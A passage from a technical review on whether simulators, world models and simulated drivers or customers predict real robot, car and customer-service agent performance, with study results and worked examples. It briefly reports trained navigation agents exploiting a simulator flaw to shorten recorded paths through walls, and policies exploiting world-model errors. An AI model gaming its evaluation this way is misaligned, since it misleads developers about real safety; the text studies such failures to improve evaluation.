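| Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

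The last row shows why a low rate of false successes proves little by itself. On the longer tasks, the model rated almost everything as a failure, both before and after the repair, so it would have scored very well on a benchmark that measured only false successes.

Labelling successful runs as failures can produce the same pessimism. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered run as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, the average value for successful actions was 0.147, compared with 0.582 under correct labels. Failures from running a policy helped less than altered demonstrations. With 140 failures of either kind, the average gap in value between successes and failures was 0.014 for policy failures and 0.124 for altered demonstrations. The two sets differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared starting actions may not fully explain the difference.

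The repair also worked on a real robot arm. Across two tests with a cup, the automatic measure counted 27 of 30 failing actions as successes before the repair and 10 of 30 after it. Repairing the model on the cup task did not clearly help with a cube.

Some of the repaired networks also control the robot, and the repair can make them worse at it. After brief training on altered grasps, one network's success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training brought it back up to 26, but by then the gap in value between original and altered actions had shrunk by half.

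Li and colleagues change where a recorded movement ends and have the world model generate a video of the result, without running the altered actions. A network trained on human annotations scores the video for visible faults, such as an object that floats after a missed grasp, and the world model is then trained to produce videos with fewer faults. In 160 test cases, human annotators found faulty interactions in 77 videos before this training and in 10 afterwards.

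This method needs few resources, but it rewards videos for looking plausible, even if they are wrong. A video of a cup slipping from a weak grip can look as natural as one of the cup staying in place, but only one matches what would really happen. The scoring network was also right about interactions in only 83% of held-out clips, so the world model could learn to exploit its errors, much as a policy exploits the errors of a world model. The separate human check makes it less likely that such exploitation explains the improvement.

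A world model with few visible faults may still rank policies poorly. GE-Sim 2.0, another world model, had faulty interactions in only 12 of the same 160 cases. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted a version of it to their own tasks, the policies' success rates in the model had a correlation of only 0.26 with their true success rates. Xu and colleagues haven't tested whether their repair improves the ranking of policies. When they used repaired models to choose the best of several candidate actions, they found no statistically clear benefit.

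## Simulated drivers and customers compared with real ones

A simulator for a robot arm mostly has to predict how objects respond to the arm, and it tends to overstate how often the arm succeeds. Simulators for driving and customer service have to predict how people respond, and they can make a controller look either better or worse than it is. A simulated driver may make room for a car that cut in dangerously, or may hit a car that any real driver would have avoided. Simulated customers are usually too lenient, though not on every task.

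### Replay, rules and learned traffic

The simplest way to fill a driving simulator with other road users is to replay a recording. Each one repeats its recorded movements, whatever the tested planner does. If the planner brakes for a yellow light that the recorded driver went through, the car behind keeps going and hits it, so the planner's score is too low. If a recorded driver slowed to let someone merge, that driver slows at the same moment for any planner, even one that cuts in too abruptly for a real driver to respond, and the score is too high. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, add that a planner trained in replayed traffic can learn to wait for a gap that always appears instead of learning to negotiate for one.

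Rule-based traffic does react. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, a the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable braking rate, s₀ the minimum gap and T the preferred time gap. On an empty road the car speeds up to v₀. When the gap s is smaller than the desired gap s*, the car brakes.

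Suppose a follower is travelling at 10 m/s and a planner's car cuts in 10 m ahead at 6 m/s. With a and b both 2 m/s², v₀ = 20 m/s, s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, the desired gap is 27 m. The formula gives an acceleration of about −12.7 m/s², which is harder braking than an ordinary car can manage. A simulator can cap the braking, but the follower still always responds at once. A real driver who looked away for 2.5 seconds would hit the planner's car, so the planner's score for cutting in is too high.

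The same rule can also make a score too low, because it responds only to the vehicle ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a junction scene in which an IDM car keeps to the centre of its lane and turns into the path of the tested car. In the same scene, a car driven by a learned model adjusts its turn to avoid the conflict, as a human driver probably would.

Learned traffic is controlled by a network trained on recordings, and it can respond to vehicles on any side. The tested car scores too high if the network has learned to predict that others will give way, a fault also found in planners' own predictors. The car scores too low if it does something rare in the recordings and the simulated drivers don't respond.

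### Planner scores in old and new traffic

nuPlan is a benchmark that tests planners in scenes taken from recorded driving, with IDM cars as the reactive traffic. Peng and colleagues replaced those cars with a learned model. It controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, which the simulator picks by distance, relative speed and heading, while the rest replay the recording. The researchers then ran eight planners in both kinds of traffic, along with a replay of what the human driver had done. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, time to collision, comfort and progress.

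| Planner | Random scenes: IDM → learned traffic | Hard scenes: IDM → learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed human drive | 75.9 → 94.3 | 68.8 → 85.9 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 → 70.8 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 91.3 → 90.5 | 76.1 → 67.4 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 56.5 → 59.8 | 42.8 → 46.1 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 60.9 → 66.2 | 49.1 → 55.7 |
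| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 → 66.3 | 52.4 → 51.1 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |

The new traffic lowered the scores of all three planners that use hand-written rules and raised those of four of the five learned planners. On the hard scenes, PDM-Hybrid was the best planner in IDM traffic, but Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF scored higher in the new traffic.

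The new scores may not be more accurate. Planners seem to do well in traffic that resembles them. PDM-Closed builds its candidate plans with the IDM, while the learned planners and the learned traffic both imitate recordings. The human drive gained 17 to 18 points, but it follows a fixed path and can't respond when IDM cars depart from the recording. Such conflicts are less likely in the new traffic because some vehicles stay on their recorded paths.

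Measurements of the traffic itself give better evidence. The tested car, controlled by Diffusion-Planner, had a collision rate of 2.33% in IDM traffic, 1.45% in the new traffic and 1.53% in replayed traffic. Times to collision in the new traffic were also much closer to those in the recordings. But these comparisons use recorded driving as the standard, and the planners did not drive on real roads, so it is unclear which scores better predict performance there.

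### When the tested car leaves the recording

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examine in *ReactSim-Bench* how simulated drivers respond when the tested car does something the recorded driver did not. They took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan and gave the car a new path in each. The new path changed the car's speed or timing in 937 scenes, its position across the road in 900 and its direction in 799. A planner proposed the paths, and people checked that other drivers could reasonably avoid the resulting conflicts.

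When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, at least one of them collided with the tested car in 83.46% of scenes. The researchers had chosen scenes with conflicts, so this figure does not show how often replay fails in an ordinary test.

Per 100 scenes, replay produced about 98 collisions in which the other vehicle was at fault, while the six learned traffic models produced between 14 and 62. But when a model controlled the tested car as well as the traffic, the number fell to between 1 and 25. For the three best models, it fell from about 14 to about 1.

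Part of this difference arises because the new paths were chosen to create conflicts. Another cause is that a model controlling every vehicle can coordinate both sides of an encounter, but not when someone else's planner drives one of them. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a contest for realistic traffic, lets the model control every vehicle, so a high score there does not prove that the simulated drivers react well to an unfamiliar planner. The CATK model matched the recordings slightly better than its predecessor SMART but caused slightly more collisions with the tested car.

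A simulated collision that a real driver would have avoided makes the planner's score too low. Zhang and colleagues can't detect the opposite error, where a simulated driver avoids a collision that a real one wouldn't, because the recordings don't contain real drivers' reactions to the new paths. A simulated driver that always gave way, smoothly and within the lane, would do extremely well on this benchmark despite adapting in the planner's favour.

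Yadav and Meisen also varied the traffic used in training. They trained a model to drive among replayed vehicles, learned reactive vehicles or an equal mixture, and tested it in six-second runs. When the model replanned every second, it collided in 2.24% of runs after replay training, 2.10% after reactive training and 2.00% after mixed training. When it replanned every half-second, the rates were 3.08%, 3.35% and 3.10%. Reactive training beat replay at five of the six replanning intervals, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

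Reactive training reduced collisions in the first second of a run by more than 23%, but replay training gave better results in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that the learned drivers drift or become passive over time, which would give the model too little practice with assertive traffic. All their tests used replayed vehicles, which can't respond to a model that has learned to negotiate, so the tests don't measure how much reactive training would help among drivers who do respond.

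### Agents tested on simulated customers

Developers test customer-service agents in a similar way, with one language model as the agent and another as the customer. A common benchmark, τ-bench, has 165 tasks for an airline and an online shop. The simulated customer receives a goal and some personal details, such as a name and a postcode, and chats with the agent. The agent passes if the company's database ends up in the expected state.

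Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did.

Customer service agents succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or sound human than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with the instructions, since one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulated customer can therefore make a test harder without being more realistic.

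Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They selected 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them. Averaged over the six levels, the success rate was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with human participants, so comparing only the averages would have hidden most of the error.

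How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first gap. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent may have failed some of the apparently impossible tasks in simulation only by chance.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. The same agent's success rate on all 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four models. Among real participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of those who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers predicted results less accurately for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7.

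The human results are an imperfect standard because the participants were playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some participants may have overlooked a request in their written instructions, whereas real customers know what they want without being told.

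The automatic check is also imperfect. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. The success rates therefore measure agreement with an expected database entry, and customers may see the outcome differently.

### Why simulated customers are easier

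Simulated customers tend to volunteer information that the agent would otherwise have to ask for. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The human participant typed just a name and postcode, admitted to being unsure about the order only when the agent later asked which one it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said straight away that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns. Zhou and colleagues found similar differences across all the tasks:

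| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach or suggest an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The last row reflects the second cause, patience with errors. When an agent opened the wrong flight booking, the human participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help and let the agent add bags to a different booking. An agent that recovers only with such a lenient customer will look better in the simulation than with people.

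Telling a model that plays the customer to be less helpful doesn't reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average error in predicted success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

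The third cause is that simulated customers rarely give up. In τ-bench, the simulated customer is told to end the conversation only once its goal is satisfied. Using people to play the customer can't fully correct this, because they are also given a goal and have little reason to lose interest in it.

### Customers who don't want to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these chats, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model a conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the parent's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated replies from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

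Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The parent was considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real replies and 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price. The share of replies in the deciding stage was 4.3% in both sets, so the simulation did not add purchases.

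Chen also told the simulated parents that they could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The table shows how much higher the simulated replies scored than the real ones. Chen's sample contained about as many buyers as non-buyers, so the last column gives results reweighted to the service's actual mix of 28% buyers and 72% non-buyers.

| Instructions | Eventual buyers | Eventual non-buyers | Actual mix |
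|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.09 | +0.40 | +0.31 |
| Permission to lose interest | −0.19 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

Even a perfect simulator would seem too keen when compared with non-buyers and too reluctant when compared with buyers, so this pattern does not establish Chen's conclusion that the new instructions only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One then writes that she is busy and never buys, while the other asks about the price and buys. The simulator has the same input in both cases, so the best it can do is produce each reply half the time. The figures in the last column avoid this problem. They suggest that letting simulated customers lose interest removed most of the average bias, although an average can hide errors that cancel out.

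Chen also compared the replies of real and simulated customers, a measure that does not depend on who eventually bought. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real replies and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the customer considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A sales agent trained on the standard simulation would therefore learn that pitching works much better than it does.

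The study may understate how lenient the simulated customers are, because it compares replies only where the real customer wrote something, so it misses the points where a real customer silently left the chat. Chen also did not measure whether the sales agent would succeed more often in a complete simulated conversation.

### Learning from real conversations

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to fit simulated customers to human behaviour. A program writes ten descriptions of customers for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a privacy-conscious sceptic. An algorithm repeatedly edits the program and keeps versions whose customers resemble real ones and cover a wide range of real customers' behaviour. It measures resemblance with 19 features of the messages, including length, politeness and how early the customer gives identifying details.

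In a blind test, judges took the new simulated customers for human in 80.4% of cases, the standard simulated customers in 46.5%, and actual people in 80.0%. The experiment with GPT-5-mini suggests that simulated customers can sound human without producing the right success rate. They can write short, blunt messages and still give the agent everything it needs.

The method also produced training conversations for an agent. In 239 chats, 36 people tested this agent and another trained on the standard simulation. The new agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. If each agent had about half the chats, the standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the new agent and 18.6% with the other.

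*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that real data help. The researchers trained one assistant with a language model playing the user and another with a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. The first assistant earned higher rewards from its simulated user, but in a study with 283 people it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while the second won 58.1%. The chats were open-ended, such as creative writing, so the result may not carry over to customer service, where the simulated user must also stick to a detailed set of facts.

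### Hostile people and real failure rates

Developers can also make simulated people deliberately difficult. Some existing tests use impatient, sceptical, confused or incoherent customers, and an equivalent driving test could use drivers who never give way. Such tests expose weaknesses that a lenient simulation hides, but they don't measure how often the system will fail in use. The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers:

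| Type of customer | Share of real customers | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 80% | 10% |
| Impatient | 18% | 40% |
| Hostile | 2% | 90% |

The real failure rate is 0.80 × 10% + 0.18 × 40% + 0.02 × 90% = 17%. A test with only patient customers gives 10%, and one with only hostile customers gives 90%.

A worst-case test is most informative when the agent passes. If the agent failed at most 1% of the time with every type of customer, its overall failure rate could not exceed 1%, however common each type was. The test must include the worst behaviour that real people show, but testers do not need to know how often it occurs. A safety proof against an opposing environment does not require that frequency either.

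A failed worst-case test is a poor guide to the overall failure rate and to what developers should fix first. Halving the failures with hostile customers would reduce the overall rate from 17% to 16.1%, while halving those with impatient customers would reduce it to 13.4%. The hostile cases may still deserve priority if their consequences are much worse, as they could be when the simulated person is a driver.

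Making simulated customers hostile doesn't correct every kind of leniency either. If a customer refuses every offer, all sales tactics fail equally, so an agent can't learn from that customer that it pitches too often. To estimate the real failure rate, developers need the failure rate for each type and the shares in the middle column. Those shares can only come from data about people. They may also depend on the agent, because an agent that keeps pitching can make patient customers impatient.

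## Simulators fitted to the agent they test

To learn how people respond to an agent such as a self-driving car, engineers have to run an agent among them. They often use the agent whose safety they want to assess, and adjust the simulator until it reproduces that agent's results. The simulator can still provide sound evidence about that same agent if new runs confirm it. But engineers often use the fitted simulator to judge a later version of the agent, or choose the simulator's settings based on the answer those settings give.

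| What engineers did | What a pass in the simulator supports |
|---|---|
| Fitted it to an agent and checked it on fresh runs of that agent | This agent performs about as well in similar real conditions |
| Fitted it to one version and used it to pass the next | Very little, unless people respond to both versions alike |
| Adjusted it until the agent passed | Nothing |
| Built it from data that the agent's own fleet collected | Good performance in situations that the fleet has often met |

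### A bolder car in an old simulator

In an invented example, a cautious car merges onto a motorway, and other drivers yield to it 98% of the time. Engineers measure this rate on the road and store it in their simulator as a constant. In the simulator, 2% of merges fail because the other driver does not yield, and a second batch of road data confirms the figure.

The developers now build a bolder version of the car, to which real drivers yield only 80% of the time. The simulator still assumes that drivers yield 98% of the time, so it shows a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 20%. The bolder car therefore passes a test that permits a failure rate of up to 5%.

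Further data on the cautious car would only make the 98% estimate more precise. The constant depends on both the drivers and the car, but the engineers treated it as a property of the drivers alone. A few real merges by the bolder car would probably reveal the mistake. Suppose the engineers reject the simulator if at least three of 20 merges fail. They would reject it 79% of the time if the true failure rate is 20%, and less than 1% of the time if it is 2%.

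They could also replace the constant with a model of what drivers respond to. Suppose that drivers care only about the width of the gap:

| Gap | Drivers yield | Share of the cautious car's merges | Share of the bolder car's merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 99% | 95% | 5% |
| Narrow | 79% | 5% | 95% |

The cautious car's average is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 79% = 98%, and the bolder car's is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 79% = 80%. A simulator that stores a separate figure for each gap width would therefore predict the bolder car's failures correctly, even though it was built only from the cautious car's data.

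Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, apply the same idea to the prediction regions of a world model. They used 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and left the world model unchanged. When they shifted the mix of movements towards larger ones, regions designed to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 55.0%. Weighting each past case by how much more often it would occur under the new mix brought coverage back to 90.9%.

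This correction requires the response to a given situation and action to stay the same. Drivers who learn to recognise the bolder car may stop yielding to it even at wide gaps, and then no weighting of the old data gives the right answer. The old data must also include the situations that the new version will meet. In the invented example, each narrow merge by the cautious car has to count 19 times, so 1,000 recorded merges are only as informative as about 55 unweighted ones. If the cautious car had never entered a narrow gap, the data would contain no narrow merges to weight.

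Mittal and Gupta's 500 calibration cases similarly shrank to an effective sample size of about 73 under the largest shift. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective size to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights no longer matched the new mix.

### A model that is right for one controller only

Control engineers studied a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they built models of machines from measurements. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, reviews this work and gives a simple example. Written as equations for an input u and an output y, it is

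machine: dy/dt = u − y

model: dy/dt = u

Under a constant input, the machine's output levels off while the model's grows without limit, so the model looks badly wrong. A controller can steer the output y towards a target r by setting the input to u = K(r − y). The machine then settles at K/(1 + K) of the target, while the model settles exactly on it. With K = 100, the machine reaches 99% of the target and the model 100%, so the model predicts the machine's output well. With K = 0.5, the machine reaches only 33%, while the model still reaches 100%. An engineer who fitted and checked the model only with K = 100 would have no warning of the large error at K = 0.5.

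Such a mismatch can also make a new controller unstable. Ruud Schrama shows this in a paper in *Selected Topics in Identification, Modelling and Control* (Bosgra and Van den Hof, 1992). His argument rests on an inequality:

cost on the real system ≤ cost on the model + mismatch under the same controller

Designing a better controller reduces the first term on the right. Fitting the model reduces the second, but only for the controller used to collect the data. A new controller may increase the mismatch again. Schrama therefore fits a model to data from the current controller, designs a slightly more demanding controller, runs it and repeats the process.

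He tested this on a mathematical system that he treated as unknown. His first model came from data collected without a controller, and it matched the system closely wherever the system's response was strong. But a controller designed from that model would have been unstable at the performance level he eventually reached. The final model, after 19 rounds, matched the uncontrolled system worst of all, but it led to a controller about as good as one designed from the system itself.

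Gevers warns that the alternation is not guaranteed to settle on a stable system or reach the best available controller. Small steps limit the error that the old data can cause, as does the allowance that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add to a safety margin.

Gevers also describes an experiment that supports fitting a model to data collected while a controller is running. Researchers estimated how high a controller's gain K could go before the system became unstable. The true limit was 2.2. They repeated the estimate 100 times, using 1,000 measurements each time. The highest gain they could certify with 95% confidence averaged 1.36 with data from the uncontrolled system and 2.04 with data from the controlled system. Data from a suitable controller can make the evidence much stronger. For a self-driving car, this is a reason to fit the simulator to the version under test instead of reusing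 a fit to its predecessor.

### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) examined whether Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, predicted how agents would perform on a real robot. They scanned a room containing cardboard obstacles and tested nine learned agents in the room and in its simulated copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

In the Habitat simulator, a robot that hit an obstacle slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so sliding around a corner was recorded as a shorter path through the wall. Trained agents learned to exploit this.

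Kadian and colleagues then searched for settings that made simulated scores agree better with real ones. They tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Agreement was best with sliding off and no random error. In the table, path efficiency is zero for a failed run and otherwise compares the shortest route with the distance travelled. The last row is calculated from their published averages.

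| | Original settings | Retuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation with real path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average error in path efficiency | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The retuning removed a real flaw, but Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine agents and real runs that they then used to measure agreement. The new correlations therefore do not show how well the simulator would predict a new agent's performance. Picking the best of 22 settings inflates the measured agreement somewhat, as picking the best of many policies inflates their measured performance.

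The inflation is probably modest, because no single agent is responsible for the improvement. If any one agent is left out, the correlation for path efficiency is between 0.83 and 0.91 with the retuned settings and between 0.47 and 0.79 with the original ones. However, all nine agents had the same basic design and training method, so the results provide little evidence about an agent built differently, or about one that learns to exploit another flaw in the simulator.

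Turning off sliding is also easier to justify than removing random error. The real robot stops when it hits something, so turning off sliding would have been right even if it had not improved the correlation. But real robots never move exactly as commanded, so a simulator without random error is inaccurate. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of this error was unrealistic. Setting the error to zero gave the best fit for these agents, but another agent might depend on perfectly accurate movements and fail on the real robot.

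A follow-up, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found a similar benefit from matching the simulated set-up to the real one. The correlation between simulated and real performance rose from −0.475 to 0.895.

### Learning from the tested agent's own runs

World models can learn from runs of the policy that engineers want to test. Ma and colleagues train and test world models on 2,989 trajectories from eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from saved versions of a robot policy called GigaBrain. The policy's runs include failures, which may reduce the bias towards success.

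Ma and colleagues keep every test trajectory out of the training data, but they split the data by episode, so the same version of GigaBrain can appear in both the training and test sets. Their test can show that a world model predicts new runs of versions it was trained on. To find out whether it also predicts the next version, they would have to train it on earlier versions and test it on a later one.

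The same issue arises with fleet data on a larger scale. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real driving logs, all recorded with the same driving policy. In 138 pairs of real and simulated episodes at intersections, the real and simulated closest distances to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. This is strong evidence that the simulator is accurate for that policy on those roads, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate for a new policy, because the other drivers in the logs were reacting to the old one.

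Collecting more miles with the same policy doesn't necessarily help. A cautious fleet may record millions of merges but hardly any into narrow gaps, which matter most for a bolder version. Recordings of human drivers can supply some of the missing merges, although people may respond differently to a robot car than to a human driver. Luo and colleagues add that engineers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations, so the logs may not reflect ordinary driving either.

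### Adjusting until the agent passes

Many simulator settings have a range of plausible values. Suppose a driver's reaction time could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 seconds, and a car's simulated failure rate rises from 1% to 12% over that range. If the developers lower the reaction time until the failure rate drops below their limit of 5%, the car is certain to pass, so the pass is no evidence that the car is safe, even though every value they tried was plausible.

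Adjusting a simulator to match real results is different, because those results can show the agent performing badly. In practice, the two kinds of adjustment can be hard to tell apart. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tuned the simulated lighting until their policy's success in simulation was "as high as possible". They may have had a good reason, since a policy trained on real images can fail in a simulator just because the images look wrong. But tuning for success can also hide real weaknesses. Here it did not invalidate the final estimates, because the researchers corrected the simulated scores with real trials that were not used in the tuning.

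This kind of adjustment is harder when one team builds the simulator and fixes its settings, and another chooses the test cases and runs the real agent. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) takes its real results from outside evaluations. Its simulated scores for picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with the results of 752 real trials. Using outside results prevents a simulator's developers from choosing convenient trials, but they can still adjust the simulator to match results that are already public. Separate teams also offer little protection if both rely on data from the same old version of the agent.

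### Testing the simulator on other agents

The most direct way to find out whether a simulator works for new agents is to fit it to some agents and test it on others. The held-out agents should differ from those used for fitting at least as much as the next version of the agent will. In the invented example, holding out a second cautious car would not expose the faulty constant.

Developers can also report a simulator's accuracy for several policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared a world model with real results for six policies from a public leaderboard, each tested in the same 90 sessions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. But as in the tests of DreamTrue by Li and colleagues, the policies never had to respond to the world model's mistakes. *PiL-World* (2026) uses a harder test, running the same frozen policy from the same starting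 image on the robot and in the world model, where the policy responds to the generated frames.

A high correlation between simulated and real scores means little if it covers very few policies. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies, with five real runs for each policy and task. Even if the scores were unrelated, three policies would produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. The study also found that tasks remained easier in its world model than in reality after extra training to stabilise long runs. However, the model tracked differences between policies better than an earlier model did.

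When only one policy is tested, the correlation between simulated and real success rates across tasks shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks that policy fails more often, not whether it would rank another policy correctly. In *X2Real* (2026), researchers copied a real test booth by hand, including its lights, objects and robot, and tested one policy trained only on real data. The correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 for all tasks. The policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so "in different ways", so a small change to the policy could affect one success rate and not the other.

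Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them if the policies can exploit the simulator. After training a policy in a simulator, engineers therefore need to recheck the simulator on that policy.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real runs

Engineers can also run the new agent many times in the simulator and a few times in reality, and use the real runs to correct the simulated average. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that evaluations based on a predictive model need validation against paired real outcomes. Prediction-powered inference uses such pairs to calculate the correction. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots in a method called SureSim. Its basic estimator is

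estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the average simulated score over N extra cases. The second is an average over n pairs, where Y_i is the real score and f_i the simulated score for the same case. If the simulator is too optimistic, the second term is negative on average and removes the bias. In the version that worked best in their experiments, the first term also includes the simulated scores from the n pairs.

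In the invented example, suppose drivers yield in 40 of 50 real merges by the bolder car. The simulated average is 98% and the correction is 80% − 98% = −18 percentage points, so the estimate is 80%. The simulator's fault doesn't bias this estimate, but because the simulator gives the same prediction for every merge, the estimate is no more precise than one from the 50 real merges alone.

A simulator saves real runs only if it predicts which cases will go well and which badly. Luo and colleagues use a related method that multiplies the simulated scores by a coefficient chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With n pairs, k extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated scores, the variance of the estimate is

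(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(Y)

With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%. The next table shows how many real trials the two methods saved.

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | more than 25% |
| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | more than 20% |
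| Robot arm, general policy, three easier positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Car at intersections, closest distance (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, speed control (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

For the car, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated runs gave as precise an estimate as 807 real runs. The savings for the robot arm are smaller than the variance formula suggests, partly because SureSim's confidence intervals must be valid even for small samples. Adding simulated runs also eventually stops helping: when Badithela and colleagues increased them to 50,000, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

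A poor simulator can sometimes become useful if engineers learn a mapping from its scores to real ones. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to train this mapping, which raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. They could not also use those 50 pairs in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

The correction is valid only if the pairs come from the agent under test and were not used to fit the simulator. Pairs from the cautious car would give a correction of about zero and leave the bolder car's failure rate at 2%. The pairs and the extra simulated cases must also represent the same mix of situations. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took their extra simulated objects from a different collection, after removing those with no real counterpart. Their guarantee therefore depends on how closely the two sets match.

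Both methods estimate average performance, which may not matter most for safety. If 138 real drives contain no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 2% per drive at 95% confidence. The simulator may produce thousands of collisions, but engineers can't tell how well it predicts real ones without any to compare against.

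## What regulators require of simulators used as safety evidence

Deaths on the road are too rare for test drives alone to show that a driverless car is safe. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary guide to the European rules, discusses a possible target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet this target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a thousand cars more than three years of driving day and night. Manufacturers therefore rely partly on simulation, as do developers of insulin pumps and aircraft collision avoidance systems.

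### Driverless cars in the European Union

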